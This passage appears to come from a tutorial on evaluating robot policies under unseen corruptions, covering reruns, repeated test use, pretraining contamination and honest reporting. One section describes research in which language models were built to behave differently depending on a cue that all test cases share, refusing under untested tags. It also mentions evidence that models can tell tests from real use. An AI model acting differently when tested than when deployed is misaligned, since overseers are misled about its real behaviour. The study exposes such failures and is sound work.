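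Variation between reruns of the same layout weakens the case for paired comparisons. In the earlier cup-arm example, pairing cut the standard error from 5.7 to 4.4 points only because the arm, whenever it failed a clean layout, also failed the corrupted version. If outcomes differ as much between reruns of a layout as between unrelated episodes, pairing leaves the standard error at 5.7 points.

Small differences between policies or conditions are hard to detect. Abbas and Seraj calculate that when 30% of pairs disagree, a difference must be at least about 27 percentage points for a test of 32 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 256 pairs, it must still be about 10 points. Large effects are easy to see. Their successful edit raised success from 27 to 106 of 128 episodes, while a random edit of the same size did not help.

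Some simulators are much more repeatable. When Liu, Sun and colleagues checked their repair of RoboCasa's images, all 192 unaffected episodes ended the same way in both runs. A tester can check how repeatable a simulator is by running the same policy twice before comparing it with anything else.

### Using the same test repeatedly

A held-out test gradually becomes a selection test if developers keep using it. Suppose 45 policies would each pass half of all possible families, and their developers all test on the same six. Each policy has a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one policy passes all six is about 51%. Its developer could then report a lower bound of 61% for a policy whose true pass rate is 50%.

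A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of policies tried, which is 45 here. The bound for a perfect score on six families then falls from 61% to 32%. This correction works even if the results aren't independent, but it requires an accurate count of the policies tried. It also assumes that the developers fixed all 45 beforehand. If they design each new policy to fix earlier failures, they can effectively be considering far more than 45 alternatives.

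Abbas and Seraj reduced this risk by developing their edits on practice seeds and freezing each one before scoring it on new seeds. They also gave seven AI agents one task each and asked them to find an edit independently. The best result had a p-value of 0.004, or 0.026 after correction for seven attempts. Their own edit succeeded in 78% of episodes on practice seeds and 83% on new seeds, so it showed no sign of overfitting to the practice seeds.

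New seeds take almost no effort to generate, but they change only the episodes, not the task, the simulator or the corruption families. Someone has to invent or collect new families, so a developer who expects to test several versions of a policy should keep some families in reserve and move each one to the selection set after testing on it.

### Unseen corruptions that the pretraining data contained

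A pretrained model may have trained on a supposedly new corruption years before the robot data existed. Li and colleagues argue that this has happened with most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, for the names of these corruptions and related ideas, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts.

Their replacement benchmark uses distortions that should be rare on the web. One rebuilds each photograph from small tiles of other pictures, and another changes the brightness of neighbouring squares in a checkerboard pattern. FID, a standard measure of distance between image collections, was about 70 between LAION and the new benchmark and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C also differed more in their scores on the new benchmark.

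Low scores alone are weaker evidence that corruptions are new to a model, because a benchmark can be difficult by design. Li and colleagues set their strongest distortions so that either people or a standard model would do no better than chance. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on this benchmark, so exposure to the test corruptions probably doesn't explain all of the robustness of models trained on web images.

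These results concern image classifiers, but many robot policies contain image networks with similar pretraining. In the cup arm's test, the pretraining images probably included JPEG artefacts, fog and motion blur. That exposure is useful if the robot will work in fog, and the measured 96% is still correct, but the score is poor evidence about corruptions absent from both the robot data and the pretraining data. Counting only the other three families lowers the bound on new families from 61% to 37%.

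Making test images more artificial reduces the risk that similar images were in the training data, but it also makes them less like anything a robot will meet. A policy's score on photographs made of tiles may be a poor guide to how it performs with a greasy lens. Corrupting commands or joint readings may avoid part of this trade-off, since web photographs contain neither.

### Policies that behave differently outside the test

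A test can also mislead if the policy responds to a feature that all the test cases share. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that do this. They began with supervised training on transcripts of two invented characters, which amounts to behaviour cloning with two demonstrators. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions tagged A and refuses those tagged B, and "Bob" does the opposite. Afterwards, the model responded as each character about half the time.

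They then continued training by reinforcement, using only questions with tag A and rewarding correct answers:

| Stage | Accuracy with tag A | Accuracy with tag B |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 40% | 40% |
| After reinforcement on tag A | 63% | 0% |

The questions were the same under both tags, so the zero under tag B doesn't come from a lack of knowledge. The extra training had made the model answer as Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses questions with tag B. The scores come from questions kept out of training, so a developer who tested new questions but always used tag A would have seen only the improvement.

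In an idealised case, the model's behaviour is a weighted mixture of fixed policies, π = Σ wᵢπᵢ. Reinforcement increases the weights of the policies that earn the most reward on the training questions. Their behaviour on other tags doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't correct it.

A larger version had six tags and 20 characters. Each character answered under three tags and refused under the other three. Training on tags A, D and F raised accuracy on those tags to about 60% and lowered it to zero on B, C and E. Another version used years as tags. Training on questions marked 2025 improved accuracy on those questions, and further training on 2026 did the same for 2026, but accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero. Regular retraining on recent cases would not have exposed the failure before 2027 arrived.

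Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put the conditional behaviour into the models, mostly using small models and obvious tags. The main result also appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model, and when two different sets of questions replaced the tags. They present the work as proof that such failures can exist, but do not estimate how often the failures arise in ordinary training. They also cite extensive evidence that leading language models can distinguish artificial tests from real use.

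A robot policy could depend on a similar cue without any intention to deceive. The cup arm's six families might all share one simulator's shadows, one table and one style of instruction. If the policy depends on those shadows, the six passes count as only one observation of how it behaves when they are present. A test can also introduce a cue by accident, as LIBERO-Plus did with its stray text.

Testers can check whether a policy depends on a cue by changing the cue while keeping the task the same, for example by using service-style instructions and camera settings in the test. A drop in success would reveal the dependence. But testers have to guess which cues matter, and they could miss one that the policy responds to.

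### Failed tests are easier to interpret

Corruption tests are still useful despite these problems. The problems mostly affect inferring from a pass how a policy will perform in untested conditions, and the tests have other uses that don't require this inference.

A failed test can refute a broad claim even if the families weren't randomly sampled. If a company claims that its ice-pouring arm works at least 60% of the time whatever is on the table, 4 successes in 50 trials with a red object are enough to reject the claim, because the 95% upper bound on the success rate in that setting is about 17%. The refutation holds even if the tester chose the red object because it seemed likely to cause trouble. A ceiling policy helps to show whether a better policy could have done the task, but the claim is false whether or not one could.

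Tests can also rank policies under the tested conditions. Vincent and colleagues compared two robot policies, RT-2 and VC-1, in three settings that required understanding symbols, reasoning or recognising people. They calculated a lower bound on RT-2's performance and an upper bound on VC-1's, each with 97.5% confidence so that both held together with at least 95% confidence. RT-2's lower bound was higher than VC-1's upper bound in every setting. This supports choosing RT-2 for similar tasks, although the order could change under other disturbances, as it did between the factors of LIBERO-Plus.

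Indicators that are easier to obtain don't clearly offer a substitute for corruption tests, which are imperfect but measure behaviour under corruption directly. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, calculated many measures of trained image classifiers, such as how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change. The measures that predicted how well a classifier would do on clean test images did not reliably predict how well it would do on corrupted ones.

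These tests may be most useful for finding the cause of a failure. Abbas and Seraj noticed that π0.5 often dropped a cube before reaching the bowl when given the instruction "put the cube then the banana in the bowl". They replayed 21 of these decisions with the same images and different wordings. The policy still dropped the cube in all 21 when they renamed it, but in only one to three when they moved "in the bowl" next to the cube. The fault was therefore in how the policy processed the instruction, and knowing this led them to the edit that worked. They could find the fault without the 21 decisions being a random sample of the situations the robot would later face.

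### Writing down a limited result

To interpret the claim "The policy is robust to unseen corruptions," a reader also needs to know the success rate, which corruptions were tested, and whether "unseen" refers to the robot demonstrations, the choice of settings or the pretraining data.

Nakai and colleagues are more careful, limiting their conclusions to the corruption sets and network designs they tested. They warn that a small gap between training and corrupted accuracy doesn't guarantee high accuracy under corruption. Likewise, a high percentage of success retained doesn't guarantee a high success rate under corruption, so a claim about robustness should include the success rates used to calculate that percentage. It should also report the worst corruption family, since an average of 90% doesn't show the 73% for the covered view.

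For the cup arm, with invented figures for the rerun and the ceiling policy, a suitable statement would be:

We fixed one trained cup-lifting policy before the test. In simulation, it succeeded in 95% of 200 clean episodes and 90% of 1,200 corrupted episodes, 200 from each of six corruption families. Success ranged from 98% under JPEG compression to 73% with a covered view. A policy trained on covered views reached 82% on them. The robot demonstrations contained none of the six families, and we did not use the families to choose settings, but the pretraining images probably contained JPEG artefacts, fog and motion blur. A rerun with the same weights and seeds changed 12% of the outcomes and gave an average success rate of 89%. We chose the families by hand and tested them one at a time on one task. These results therefore don't give a success rate for other disturbances, for combinations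 of disturbances or for a physical robot.
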